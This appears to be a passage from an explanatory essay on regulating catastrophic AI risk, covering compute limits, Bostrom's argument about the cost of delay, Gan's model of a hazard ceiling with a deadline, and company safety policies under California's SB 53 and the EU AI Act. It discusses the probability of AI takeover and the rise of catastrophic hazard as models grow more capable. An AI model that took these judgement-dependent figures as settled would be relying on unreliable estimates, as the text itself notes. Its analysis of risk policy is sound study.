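AI Futures Project acknowledges several weaknesses in its proposal. Companies would pressure the assessors, a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked, and a monthly limit gives companies little reason to invest in long-term safety research. Limits on computing power are easier to check. For example, the government could require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. But such rules treat careful and reckless companies alike. They also slow development mostly early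 on, when the danger is still relatively low.

### What delay costs

Nick Bostrom defends accepting high risks for a different reason. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and such an AI might cure ageing.

As in Jones's calculations, longer lives can justify a very high risk. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, but could expect to live about 1,400 years if their yearly risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building the AI immediately would then give them more expected years of life than never building it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97 percent.

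However, the 97 percent figure compares building now with never building, while a threshold usually delays building. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the population. With the AI Futures Project's figures, building at full speed gives each person 0.25 × 1,400 = 350 expected years. Waiting a year to reduce the risk to 40 percent gives about 0.9925 × 0.6 × 1,400 = 834 expected years. Delay therefore gives people many more expected years if they use the time to make the AI much safer. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion under many of his assumptions. He favours moving quickly until the AI is nearly ready and then pausing briefly, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

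His calculation covers only people who are already alive. Future generations would lose almost nothing from a year's delay, but extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Anyone who gives their lives much weight should therefore accept a far longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A government may be unable to limit both danger and delay. Gan models this problem using AI Futures Project's example, in which a company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The hazard combines a state risk from the current model with a step risk from moving to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−S).

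At full speed, the hazard rate starts at about 0.005 per month, rises slowly for a year, then rises steeply to 1.2 per month by month 18. Three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. Gan's regulator promises to keep the industry's rate below 0.049 per month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

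Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 per month, which is 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, the company needs safety knowledge, S, of at least ln 57, or about 4.05. Under Gan's baseline assumption, S would grow by at most 0.236 a month even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, so reaching that level would take at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30-month deadline. If safety research were half as productive, it would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

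Gan also describes a plan that can keep both promises. The company spends a year on safety research alone while its computing power quadruples. It then follows the original path to stronger models, which now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the baseline. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

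The ceiling alone would not guarantee such a low risk, because a hazard rate of 0.049 per month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan is much safer because its hazard rate stays far below the ceiling most of the time. If safety research achieved nothing, rules that diverted computing power to it would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower progress adds state risk.

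All of these percentages depend on judgement. The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the one-year lead come from AI Futures Project. Gan sets the baseline productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the model can't provide independent evidence that safety research works that well. Gan also cites lower estimates of the danger, from forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25 percent and from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would not change how productive safety research has to be, as long as the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion.

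The plan also assumes that early safety research will keep protecting later models. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as models improved, safety research would have to be more productive than in the baseline. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable model is complete and that companies obey the rules. The most useful lesson from Gan's model is that a regulator can't responsibly promise both a ceiling and a deadline until somebody measures how much safety research reduces the risk.

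### What companies and laws require

Most developers have not committed to a maximum probability of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the leading companies have published fuller safety policies, but these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. It praises Anthropic's policy for its detail and its commitment to outside audits, but recommends that the company replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk and restore promises to pause that it weakened in the policy's third version.

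Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests whenever the effective computing power used for training had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. This measure includes improvements in algorithms, so tests would become more frequent if AI began to speed up research. The third version, from 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a risk report using information from several companies, but AI Futures Project notes that the report gives no numerical estimates of risk.

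Legislators increasingly rely on AI companies' own policies, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a policy explaining the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and to review it at least once a year. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no numerical probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

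The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Koessler and colleagues support using computing power only to decide which models need a closer look, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A voluntary code that accompanies the law asks companies to define levels of risk by what their models can do, and allows them to add risk estimates. Companies that sign it review their policies at least every 12 months and normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

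These intervals may be too long if AI begins to speed up its own development. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard crosses the ceiling in month 13 and is 24 times as high five months later. A company that reviewed its models in month 12 would find the hazard below the ceiling, and the dangerous period would be over by its next review six months later.
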